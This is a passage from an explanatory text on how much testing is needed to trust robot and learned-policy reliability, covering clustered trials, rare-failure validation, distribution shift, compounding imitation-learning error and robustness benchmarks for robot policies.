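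Ranking many policies takes more evidence, because seven policies make 21 pairs and an error in any pair makes the ranking wrong. The *AnyRank* method divides the permitted risk of error among the pairs. When it settles one pair, it redistributes that pair's share to the rest. This saved up to half the hardware trials in experiments at 90% confidence. After 5,106 trials of seven policies, five were still tied, with average progress scores between 0.403 and 0.459. Rankings based on human preferences put the same five in a definite order, but that order changed as more data came in.

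### Many trials in few places

Evaluators often reach a respectable number of trials by repeating a task in the same few places. Suppose they visit 10 homes, chosen at random, and run 20 trials in each. Like frames from one video clip, trials in one home are not independent, because they share its lighting, furniture and floor. Write ρ for the correlation between two trials in the same home. It is 0 if one trial's result carries no information about the next, and 1 if all the trials in a home turn out alike. With J homes and m trials in each, the average result is as uncertain as it would be from

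n_eff = Jm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 200 trials carry the information of about 30. If the robot succeeds in 90% of them, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points in each direction instead of the 4 that an analyst would get by ignoring the homes. It should really be a little wider still, since ten homes give only a rough idea of how much homes differ.

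More trials in the same homes barely help, because n_eff approaches J/ρ as m grows. That limit is 33 for these ten homes. At the same correlation, three homes, the number in the *π0.5* trials, could give the equivalent of at most 10 independent trials. One trial in each of 34 homes would give a larger n_eff than any number of trials in these ten.

The effect is even larger when the robot has a perfect record. Suppose a robot either always works in a given home or always fails there, because of a glass door or a dark carpet. Ten homes without a failure then show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails in fewer than 26% of homes, however long it was tested in each. To get that figure below 5%, evaluators would have to test it in 59 homes without a failure.

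Whether clustering matters depends on the claim. In the towel-folding comparison, the 50 trials of each policy came from five starting arrangements, repeated ten times each. They are good evidence about which policy is better on those five arrangements. If the five are treated as a sample of all the ways a towel might lie on the table, a correlation of 0.3 between trials from the same arrangement would make the 50 trials about as informative as 14 independent ones.

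### Failures too rare to count

A success rate of 90% might be acceptable for folding towels, but engineers in older industries demand far lower failure rates for failures that kill people. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, quote a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a critical system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

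In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that a manufacturer could not feasibly show by testing that it had met such a requirement. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One unit on test would take an average of 1,141,550 years to fail, and 10,000 units running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. A single failure gives only a crude estimate of the rate. Under the zero-failure rule, the units would have to run about three times as long without any failure.

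Kalra and Paddock applied the rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. Human drivers in the United States were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car's death rate is no higher, its makers would need to test it for 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so testing can establish their rates with fewer miles.

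The warehouse cart has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the operator will tolerate one serious injury in 10 million encounters between carts and people. Showing that the carts meet this limit takes about 30 million encounters without an injury. One cart that meets 200 people a day would need about 410 years to reach that number, and a hundred carts would need about four years.

When developers repair a system after each failure, the gaps between failures tend to lengthen, and reliability growth models use those gaps to predict how reliable the repaired version is. Littlewood and Strigini show that these repairs bring diminishing returns, using data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and repairs, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054. The estimate rose less than fourfold, while total running time rose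 nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the system less. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

Butler and Finelli extrapolated such a trend for a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to below 0.001 after six repairs. To reach the aircraft requirement, its developers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The models also generally assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and only another long run without failures could rule that out. This objection is serious for a learned rule, because retraining on a few missed pictures can change its answers to pictures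 it used to get right.

Using redundant sensors to reduce the number of trials relies on the assumption that they fail independently. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Testing each sensor to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 encounters. But a person lying behind a pallet may be hard for both sensors to detect. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to separately written versions of a program, because experiments cannot confirm that the versions fail independently at the levels in question. Checking the cart's one-in-a-million claim directly, without assuming independence, would take 3 million encounters.

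### What earlier evidence can add

Evaluators usually have some evidence before a test, such as results from an earlier version, a similar robot or a laboratory. They can include it by using Bayesian statistics. They describe their beliefs before the test as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and update it with each result.

An evaluator who initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely needs 298 trials without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, one fewer than the zero-failure rule requires. Even after those trials, the evaluator should put the probability of at least one failure in the next 298 at almost one half.

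Real prior evidence saves more trials. Two hundred clean trials of the same policy in the same conditions would leave only 99 to run. If they came from an older version of the policy or another building, deciding how many of the 200 should count takes judgement, and counting too many makes the final claim too optimistic.

*AnyRank* avoids this danger by using earlier evidence only to plan the test. Predictions from a simulator or past trials determine which pairs of policies get more of the permitted risk at the start, but only hardware trials can decide which policy in a pair is better. The guarantee still held in one experiment where the predictions had almost no correlation with real performance (0.05). However, the gain from good predictions was small. For a towel-folding task, predictions with a correlation of 0.89 reduced the number of hardware trials from 204 to 195.

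For very rare failures, confidence after testing depends almost entirely on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining test results with other evidence lets engineers validate higher levels of reliability, but not ultra-high ones. Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from the design and past products, that a system fails once in 10⁹ hours, and think there is a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 10⁵ hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, their confidence should rise only to 90.1%. To reach 99%, they would have to run the system for about 240,000 hours, or 27 years, without a failure.

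## How do deployment conditions come to differ from test conditions?

All these trial counts depend on the assumption that evaluators draw test conditions from the same distribution the robot will encounter in deployment. Any difference between the test and deployment distributions is called a distribution shift. How much a shift matters depends on which part of the distribution has changed. Sometimes the robot itself causes the shift.

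### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint probability of an input x and its correct answer y splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

For the cart, P(x) is how often each picture comes up, and P(y | x) is the probability that a given picture has a person in it. P(y) is how often a person is ahead, and P(x | y) is how often each picture comes up when a person is ahead or when the aisle is empty. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) catalogued the ways these factors can change.

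Covariate shift is a change in P(x) without a change in P(y | x). If half the warehouse's lamps fail, the cart's camera takes more dark pictures, but the correct answer for any given picture stays the same.

Prior shift, also called label shift, is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, the warehouse might hire temporary staff before Christmas, so that people appear in 20% of the pictures instead of 2% but look just like the people in the test.

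Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct output for input x. For example, a robot on a waste-sorting line drops drinks cartons into the rubbish, which is correct until the city starts recycling them. The cartons still look the same, but they now belong in a different bin.

Covariate shift changes the mix of easy and hard pictures the robot gets, but it leaves the correct rule unchanged, because the best answer for a picture depends only on P(y | x), which stays the same. Concept shift changes P(y | x) and so generally changes the correct rule, which means a sorting robot with a perfect test score could then be wrong about every carton.

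Label shift can change the correct rule only if some pictures are ambiguous. Suppose a dark smudge appears in 1% of the pictures with a person and 0.1% of those without. When 2% of all pictures contain a person, Bayes' rule gives a 17% chance that a picture with the smudge contains one. When 20% do, the chance is 71%, so a classifier that picks the likelier answer should switch to "person".

Label shift also changes some error figures but not others. The cart's miss rate of 1.55% and false-stop rate of 1% stay the same after the Christmas hiring, because each is calculated only from pictures that have the same correct answer. But the number of misses per 100,000 pictures rises from 31 to 310, and the share of stops that are false falls from 33% to 4%.

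Analysts can't always tell from unlabelled work pictures which kind of shift has happened. If the cart starts stopping twice as often, there may be more people about, or the classifier may be mistaking a new kind of pallet wrapping for people. Tasche (2023) points out that different joint distributions can match the observed inputs perfectly, so analysts need a further assumption to choose between them. They often go by cause and effect. A person in the aisle causes the picture, which suggests label shift, whereas a fruit's visible bruises determine its grade, which suggests covariate shift. This is only a guide, because failed lamps can change how people look to the camera, and so change P(x | y), even though the person still causes the picture.

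### The cart in dim light

Of the 2,000 test pictures with a person in them, 1,900 were bright and 100 were dim. The classifier missed 19 people in the bright pictures, or 1%, and 12 in the dim ones, or 12%. Suppose that 60% of the cart's encounters at work are in dim light. Its miss rate there is

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 12% = 7.6%

The test's 95% interval was about 1.1% to 2.2%. Only the mix of bright and dim encounters has changed since then. The evaluators counted correctly, and the classifier is no worse in bright or dim light than it was.

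The 7.6% is a rough figure, because the dim-light rate behind it comes from only 100 pictures and has a 95% interval of 6.4% to 20%. But even a dim-light rate of 6.4% would give 4.2% overall, nearly twice the top of the original interval. Evaluators can correct the score for the new mix if they recorded the lighting, but without that record they couldn't tell from the 1.55% figure that it needed correcting.

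### Policies that cause their own shift

A policy can run into unfamiliar conditions even when its surroundings have not changed. In behaviour cloning, developers train the policy on states that a human demonstrator visited, where a state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. A mistake may take the policy to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

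*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty from a learned policy's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the policy's average probability of choosing a different action from the demonstrator's, measured on the states the demonstrator visits. A test on held-out demonstrations estimates ε.

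Until its first mistake, the policy visits the same states as the demonstrator. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate on the demonstrator's states at that step. In the worst case the policy never recovers, and the remaining steps add at most T to the cost. Summing over all the steps gives an extra cost of at most T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), and since the ε_t add up to Tε,

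J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost, π is the learned policy and π* is the demonstrator's. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 10. Doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound to 40. If mistakes had no after-effects, the bound for 100 steps would be 0.1.

Some problems do behave this way. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but afterwards it has to use its own prediction. With the same error rate and 100 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes.

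### How DAgger changes the bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The demonstrator first performs the task, and the developers fit a policy to the recordings. They then run that policy, and the demonstrator gives the action he or she would have taken in each state it reaches. The developers add these actions to the earlier data, fit a new policy to all of it and repeat. Finally, they keep the policy that does best in validation.

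To see why this helps, let ε′ be the policy's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Imagine that the policy takes the first few steps of a task and the demonstrator finishes it. Letting the policy take one more step before the handover adds at most uε′ on average, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the demonstrator's cost of finishing. After T such changes the policy is doing the whole task, so

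J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′

If the demonstrator can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, as when a gripper drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost then grows with the square of T again.

The algorithm's guarantee is about ε′. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of no more than uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The proof requires a strongly convex training loss. ε_N may be larger than the original ε, because one policy now has to handle both the demonstrator's states and the states that follow mistakes.

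Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy that learned only from a person's driving kept falling off, and more laps didn't help. The laps were nearly all alike, so they showed little about how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of data, the policy no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position missing from its training data. Policies trained with DAgger learned to get free.

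DAgger requires letting an unfinished policy act and having someone label the states it reaches. A fall does no damage in a game, but it can damage a physical robot. Evaluators face a similar difficulty, because held-out demonstrations estimate ε, and only trials of the policy itself reach the states that determine ε′. Retraining changes which states the policy reaches, so trials of an older version are weaker evidence about the new one.

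### When the quadratic growth is avoidable

The quadratic bound has one factor of T because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps, and another because of how much harm that mistake can do. In 2024 Foster, Block and Misra showed that both factors can disappear. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) summarises their result as showing that a suitable training loss can stop the length of the task from harming performance at all. They used the log loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the demonstrator's action.

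In a simple case, the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, and the candidate policies include the demonstrator's. Let q be the probability that a learned policy acts differently from the demonstrator anywhere in the task. If total scores vary by at most R, the learned policy's average score is at most Rq worse than the demonstrator's. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, R is 1 for any number of steps.

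To limit q, developers can treat each complete demonstration as a single example. The earlier formula for PAC learning then applies unchanged, as long as the demonstrations are independent. If there are 3.5 billion candidate policies and one of them matches 2,500 demonstrations completely, then with 95% confidence it departs from the demonstrator in at most 1% of tasks. This limit doesn't depend on the number of steps, provided that longer tasks don't require a larger set of candidates. If every step has its own cost, R and therefore the bound grow with T, but only linearly.

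This argument holds only if the policy can match the demonstrator's actions exactly. A policy can realistically do this when choosing between "left" and "right", but a robot arm's commands are continuous, so a learned command will nearly always be slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore conclude that the reassuring results don't apply to most robot control.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, analyse how fast small errors can grow. Suppose the gripper is a distance e from where the demonstrator would have had it, and the policy's command is off by up to η even in familiar states. If the policy responds to the displacement one for one, its command is off by up to e + η. Adding this to the existing displacement gives up to

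e + (e + η) = 2e + η

In the worst case, the displacement can roughly double at every step, so a displacement of a tenth of a millimetre could exceed 10 centimetres after ten steps. In many tasks it grows far more slowly.

Most current robot policies use action chunking, choosing several actions at once and carrying them out before choosing again. All the commands in a chunk of k steps depend on the displacement e at its start, so the displacement can grow to at most (k + 1)e + kη by the end. In the example, a ten-step chunk would turn the tenth of a millimetre into at most 1.1 millimetres plus 10η. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a policy that chooses a new action at each step from an observation k steps old. The older observation tends to be closer to the demonstrations because less error had built up by then.

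On 90 simulated household and kitchen tasks, policies that acted one step at a time on the latest picture succeeded in 68.9% of trials, compared with 89.2% for chunked policies and 94.0% for delayed ones. Compounding error accounts for only part of this difference. When opening a drawer, for example, the human demonstrators paused at the handle before pulling. The picture barely changes during the pause, so a policy given only the latest picture cannot determine when to start pulling. It departs from the demonstrations at that point and ends up in unfamiliar states.

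Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this problem can occur even in physically stable systems, in which disturbances die away by themselves. For some of these systems, any smooth policy without randomness that learns only from demonstrations can have an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens because the demonstrations are compatible with two different systems, and corrections that steady one destabilise the other. More varied demonstrations can prevent this, and so can chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in stable systems, sufficiently long chunks keep the accumulated error within a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the task.

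### How people change the conditions

Developers can easily misjudge what people will do around a robot. The newsletter Understanding Robots describes how Fetch Robotics tested its warehouse picking robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't always do so, and the company found that this small difference greatly affected how well its algorithms worked.

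People may also change their behaviour because of the robot. Workers who have learned that the cart stops for them may start stepping in front of it at closer range. Suppose the classifier misses 1% of people at a distance but 6% of those closer than two metres, who are often only partly in the frame. If 5% of encounters are that close, the overall miss rate is 1.25%. If the share rises to 30% as people come to trust the cart, the rate doubles to 2.5%. Workers could instead learn to keep out of its way, which would lower the rate. Pictures taken before the cart arrived cannot show how people will behave once they are used to it, and a short trial with new users may not either.

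### Wear, ageing sensors and software updates

Robots themselves change too. According to Understanding Robots, some of Agility Robotics' older machines occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had flexed out of position over time. Testing more new robots would not have exposed this fault, because it appeared only with age.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five things that can change in a robot's interaction with its surroundings: the starting situation, how sensors turn a situation into an observation, how the robot carries out its policy, how the world responds, and the reward. For example, a scratched lens or an ageing sensor changes the observations, and a worn gripper changes what happens when the robot squeezes a cup.

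They keep these changes separate from a policy's drift into poorly covered states, which can happen while all five stay the same. In their experiments on small simulated grids, no learning method coped best with every kind of change. None of the published studies they selected for comparison tested a change in the sensors or in how the policy is carried out. Those studies don't represent the whole field. Still, a claim that a robot is "robust to distribution shift" should at least name the changes it was tested against.

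Software updates can cause several of these changes at once. Replacing the cart's classifier calls for a new test, but so can updates that leave the classifier unchanged. An update to the camera's exposure control changes the pictures the classifier receives, and new route-planning software may send the cart down aisles where it meets more people. A faster cart also has less time to correct a miss when the next picture arrives. A test result applies only to a particular combination of hardware, software and surroundings, even if the learned rule never changes.

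### Data from convenient places

Often the test data differed from working conditions from the start, because developers collected them where it was easy. Let s(x) be the chance that a situation x gets into the test set when it occurs. The test distribution is then proportional to the deployment distribution multiplied by that chance:

T(x) ∝ s(x) D(x)

In the cart's test, 5% of encounters were dim, compared with 60% at work. A bright encounter was therefore about 28 times as likely as a dim one to enter the test set. This could easily happen if the engineers recorded mostly during the day. If they had never recorded at night, s(x) would be zero for night-time encounters, and reweighting the pictures could not show how the classifier performs at night.

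Developers can also select demonstrations by outcome. The simulated tasks that Lazzati and colleagues used each come with 50 human demonstrations, all successful. Successful examples are sensible to imitate, but a collection without failures may contain few recoveries from serious mistakes. A policy trained without examples of recovery can fail as the one in the racing game did.

Convenience also affects physical trials. Fauna Robotics taught a robot to walk, and it managed almost every surface until it tripped on an extremely high-friction, textured carpet. The company's chief technology officer said the team went back to the office and bought a lot of carpets. Practice on those should help the robot walk on carpet, but it gives much weaker evidence about how the robot will walk on wet tiles or loose gravel.

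## How far does performance fall when conditions change?

Fauna's engineers found out about the textured carpet by accident. Researchers can also change conditions on purpose and count how many more trials fail. They often do this in simulation, where new scenes are easy to create and they can test every policy under exactly the same change.

### Forty-two changes in simulation

LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many policies now succeed in over 90% of its trials, but its test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou et al., 2025) varied the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings, and reported that success rates above 90% could fall to zero. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei et al.) reported falls in success rate from 95% to below 30% after modest changes. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting pose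 were among the most damaging.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added changes that happen while the robot is working. It tested 17 policies on eight tasks. The tests included 22 kinds of change before a trial, such as moving the target, adding clutter or rewording the instruction, and 20 during it, such as moving the target as the gripper approaches or making the first grasp fail. Each change keeps the goal the same and is meant to leave the task physically possible. People checked that the tasks were still possible by watching videos of every changed task.

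| Success rate (%) | Ordinary conditions | Changes before the trial | Changes during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| π0 | 63.8 | 38.6 | 35.3 |
| Mean of all 17 | 89.5 | 57.4 | 62.9 |

Every policy lost at least 16 points when conditions changed. The average loss was 26.5 points for changes during a trial and about 32 points for changes before it. FastWAM beat π0.5 by 4.5 points in ordinary conditions but trailed it by 3.7 points when conditions changed during the trial and by 10.8 points when they changed beforehand.

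These averages combine kinds of change that had very different effects. Rewording the instruction lowered most policies' success rates by only a few percentage points. A lasting change to the timing of the robot's control, such as a constant delay, left 15 of the 17 policies with success rates of 5% or less, while LingBot-VA still succeeded in 86.7% of trials. With the camera in a new position from the start, π0.5 never succeeded. It also matters when the change happens. LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of trials when the container or surface that should receive the object was in a new position from the start, but in only 29.2% when it moved during the trial. With camera changes, LingBot-VA did better when the change came during the trial (60.8%) than when it was present from the start (6.3%).

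More frequent observations did not reliably improve performance. On five changes that required a new plan, five policies averaged 21.6% when they carried out a whole chunk of actions between observations, 24.1% when they carried out half a chunk, and 19.2% when they carried out an eighth.

Two changes together can reduce success far more than either alone. The same five policies succeeded in at least 69% of trials after a change to the fit between an object and its container, and in at least 86% after a change of colour. With both changes, none exceeded 13%. π0.5 succeeded in 70.0% of trials after the fit change and 92.5% after the colour change, so its rate with both would have been about 65% if the changes had caused failures independently. However, all five results are close to 12.5%, the rate for a policy that always succeeds at one of the eight tasks and always fails the other seven.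 Part of the drop may therefore come from how those particular combinations were built. Other pairs reduced success much less. For example, all five policies stayed above 73% when an object's size and the table's texture changed together.

The study is a preprint, and all its trials are simulated. The changes don't include mass, friction or stiffness, and a dropped object reappears somewhere within reach. Zhou and colleagues kept the eight tasks out of their own training data, but the policies' developers may have trained on them. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran per task, but most of the published rates are multiples of 1/60, which suggests about 30. When they reviewed and corrected changed tasks, they used π0.5 to run them, which could have favoured it slightly.

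### Mirrors

In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five policies in simulation with one or two upright mirrors beside the robot's work area, or with a reflective tabletop. Few developers would think to test these changes. Four of the policies attempted each of eight tasks 15 times in every condition. The fifth, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that steered the robot by calling software tools, attempted each task five times.

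Without mirrors, the policies succeeded in 60.8% to 72.5% of trials. Across the three mirror conditions, the average drop in success rate ranged from 10.8 percentage points for Astra (95% interval 1.7 to 20.0) to 56.7 points for Rex-M1 Preview, which fell from 66.7% to 4.2% on the reflective tabletop.

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the trials of two policies with plain panels of the same shape. With two mirrors, the policy Awomo-0.5 failed in 42 trials where it had succeeded with the panels, and succeeded in only 3 where it had failed with them. Reflections clearly did some harm, but the published counts imply that the plain panels alone caused much of the drop in success. The policy WALL-OSS succeeded in 67.5% of trials in the open scene, about 26% with one plain panel and 21.7% with one mirror. It succeeded in about 34% with two panels and 15.0% with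 two mirrors.

A reflective tabletop does not obstruct the robot, but on three grasping tasks it cut the VPP2 policy's success rate from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of the trials on that tabletop, the gripper closed and lifted empty. Liu and colleagues did not test a non-reflective version of the tabletop, so the surface's unfamiliar appearance may account for part of the fall.

### Physical robots and unfamiliar homes

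Liu and colleagues then tested π0.5 and FastWAM on a physical robot arm, running each policy 10 times on each of four tasks in each condition. π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of its 40 trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM's rates were 60%, 30% and 10%. Forty trials per condition are too few to measure the losses precisely, but π0.5's drop from 31 successes to 11 is too large to be plausibly due to chance. Both policies failed because of a change that a person would hardly notice while doing the task, as did the pouring robot that Vincent and colleagues tested beside a second red object.

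Homes differ in many ways at once. *π0.5*, a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, says that developers had tested earlier policies of this kind in places that closely matched the training data. The company tested the π0.5 policy only in unfamiliar places, using mock homes to compare versions and the three real homes for the most realistic test. This is harder than testing in a familiar room, but measuring how much performance the policy loses in unfamiliar rooms would require trials of the same policy in both. *π0.7* (2026), a paper on a successor, claims that the newer policy can follow varied instructions in unfamiliar environments, including multi-stage tasks with various kitchen appliances.

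*Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes tests in unfamiliar surroundings, with 250 trials of each picking policy and 100 of each policy for opening or closing things, as well as tests by three outside institutions. Each combination of scene and object was tested 10 times, so the 250 trials cover 25 combinations. People told the policy where to make contact in these tests, so the results leave out any errors a robot would make in choosing the point itself.

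New tasks can reduce performance as much as new surroundings. In the *LocoManiLab* (2026) tests of humanoid robot policies, XR-1 succeeded in 80.2% of trials on tasks it had trained on and 25.2% on new ones. When the scene was also new, the best policy succeeded in only 15.5%. Each new task had 10 trials, so results for single tasks are less reliable than averages over many tasks.

### Training that reduces the loss

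Broader training data improves performance in new settings, with diminishing returns. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compares policies trained on 17 simulated kitchen tasks in 5, 25 or 2,500 kitchens. In ten kitchens outside the training data, they succeeded in 29.6%, 39.6% and 44.7% of trials, respectively. The first fivefold increase in kitchens added 10 percentage points, and the next hundredfold increase added about 5.

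Developers can also train on the disturbances themselves. Zhou and colleagues gave π0.5 further training on 800 demonstrations with changed conditions and 800 ordinary ones, then tested it on tasks left out of this training, using the same five families of change. The average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. The average gain in the other four families was under 9 points, and success with a displaced camera reached only 20.8%. The experiment shows that a policy can carry a learned response over to new tasks, but it doesn't test whether practice with obstacles also prepares the policy for other kinds of change, such as a delay.

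Reinforcement learning gives a policy practice in the states that follow its own mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained policies on both physical and simulated demonstrations, then had them practise in simulation while still training on the physical demonstrations to preserve what they had learned from them. On four physical tabletop tasks, with 82 trials in each of two sessions, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 26.7% of trials after training on physical demonstrations alone, 45.9% after training on both kinds and 66.1% after the added practice. A second policy, OpenVLA, succeeded in 9.1%, 40.0% and 64.0% of trials under the same three conditions.

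Those figures measure success in familiar conditions. Shi and colleagues tested changed conditions only with π0.5 on picking up and placing objects, using new kinds of object and starting poses outside the training range. Performance fell least for the version with reinforcement learning. This physical evidence is encouraging, but it comes from one task and one trained copy of each version.

Performance under changed conditions can also depend on the policy. *Direct Action-Manifold Modeling for Efficient and Robust Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports 459 trials per policy with new lighting, clutter or objects. In the cluttered scenes, the policy it introduces succeeded in 94 of 162 trials, while two others succeeded in 9 and 14.

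### Do ordinary scores predict shifted ones?

If the policy with the best ordinary score also did best after any change, developers could at least choose between policies without testing every change. Research on image classifiers gave some reason to hope for this. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order. The newest and highest-scoring ones did not lose the most accuracy, which suggests that years of reuse had not produced classifiers that merely suited the old test pictures.

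Part of the drop was an artefact, because even a careful attempt to repeat a test can change its distribution. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the difficulty of the original pictures by estimating how often paid workers agreed with each label. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that noise in those estimates had made the new set harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points remained unexplained.

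*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021), which named the pattern, plotted the ordinary accuracy of many classifiers against their accuracy on shifted data, such as photographs from new sources, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. With suitably scaled axes, the points often lay close to a straight line. Exceptions included tissue slides from new hospitals and some kinds of artificial image noise. When the points do form a line, developers can use it to predict a new classifier's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy, but they first have to test some classifiers on the shifted data to find the line.

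Robot policies follow the pattern only loosely. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the correlation between success in ordinary conditions and success when conditions change during a trial is 0.94 across the 17 policies, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Three weaker policies, with ordinary success rates between 63.8% and 80.4%, account for much of that correlation. Among the other 14, it is 0.77, and for changes made before the trial it is 0.64. An ordinary score can therefore help screen out poor policies, but it is much less useful for choosing among good ones. For example, OpenVLA-OFT and MolmoAct2 differ by 0.1 points in ordinary conditions and by 12.3 points under both groups of changes.

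Other robot studies contain similar reversals. A policy called SmolVLA did better than one called PRTS on the familiar tasks in *LocoManiLab* and worse on the new ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, Rex-M1 Preview and Astra were within 2 points of each other without mirrors but 43 points apart on the reflective tabletop. (Liu and colleagues caution that the policies had different time and computing limits, so this is not a controlled ranking.)

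Scores computed from stored recordings may predict even less. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) compares 67 such measures, calculated on held-out demonstrations, with trained policies' success on the robot. None tracked success reliably across different types of policy. Among 21 versions of one type, five measures of how smooth the predicted movements were did track success at inserting an object, with absolute correlations of 0.70 to 0.80. None tracked success at picking it up, perhaps because grasps go wrong at first contact and a recording can't show how the object responds.

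### Equal scores from different cues

Two policies with the same ordinary score can differ greatly after a change. D'Amour and colleagues offered an explanation in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different rules that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Small accidents of training can then decide which rule developers get.

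Suppose everyone in the cart's training and test pictures wears a reflective vest. One classifier learns to detect the outline of a person and another learns to detect the vest. Both miss 1.55% of the people in the test, and no larger test from the same source would separate them. Visitors without vests then start coming to the warehouse and make up 5% of encounters. If the vest classifier misses 60% of them, its overall miss rate rises to

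0.95 × 1.55% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.5%

The outline classifier stays at 1.55% as long as vests don't affect it. The vest is an accidental cue, meaning that it correlates with the right answer in the available data but not everywhere the robot works.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, varying only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on the ordinary ImageNet test, but their accuracies differed far more on pictures with altered contrast or coarser pixels. A developer who tests one copy and then retrains the classifier could therefore get nearly the same ImageNet score but a different weakness. The same uncertainty applies to Shi and colleagues' comparison, because they tested only one trained copy of each version.

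Zhou and colleagues saw signs that policies that do well on LIBERO rely on accidental cues. Policies still made the usual grasping movement when the target object was removed, and still reached for its usual position when it was moved. When the instruction was replaced with meaningless symbols, the robot's movements hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues note that these examples don't prove that the policies had memorised their movements, but relying on the object's usual position would explain why policies that score well on the ordinary test do so badly when the object moves.

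Most of the policies lost little performance when Zhou and colleagues reworded the instruction. That could mean the policies understood the new wording or that they ignored instructions altogether. To tell which, evaluators need to give an instruction with a different meaning in the same scene and check that the robot does something different.

### From sensitivity to a success rate

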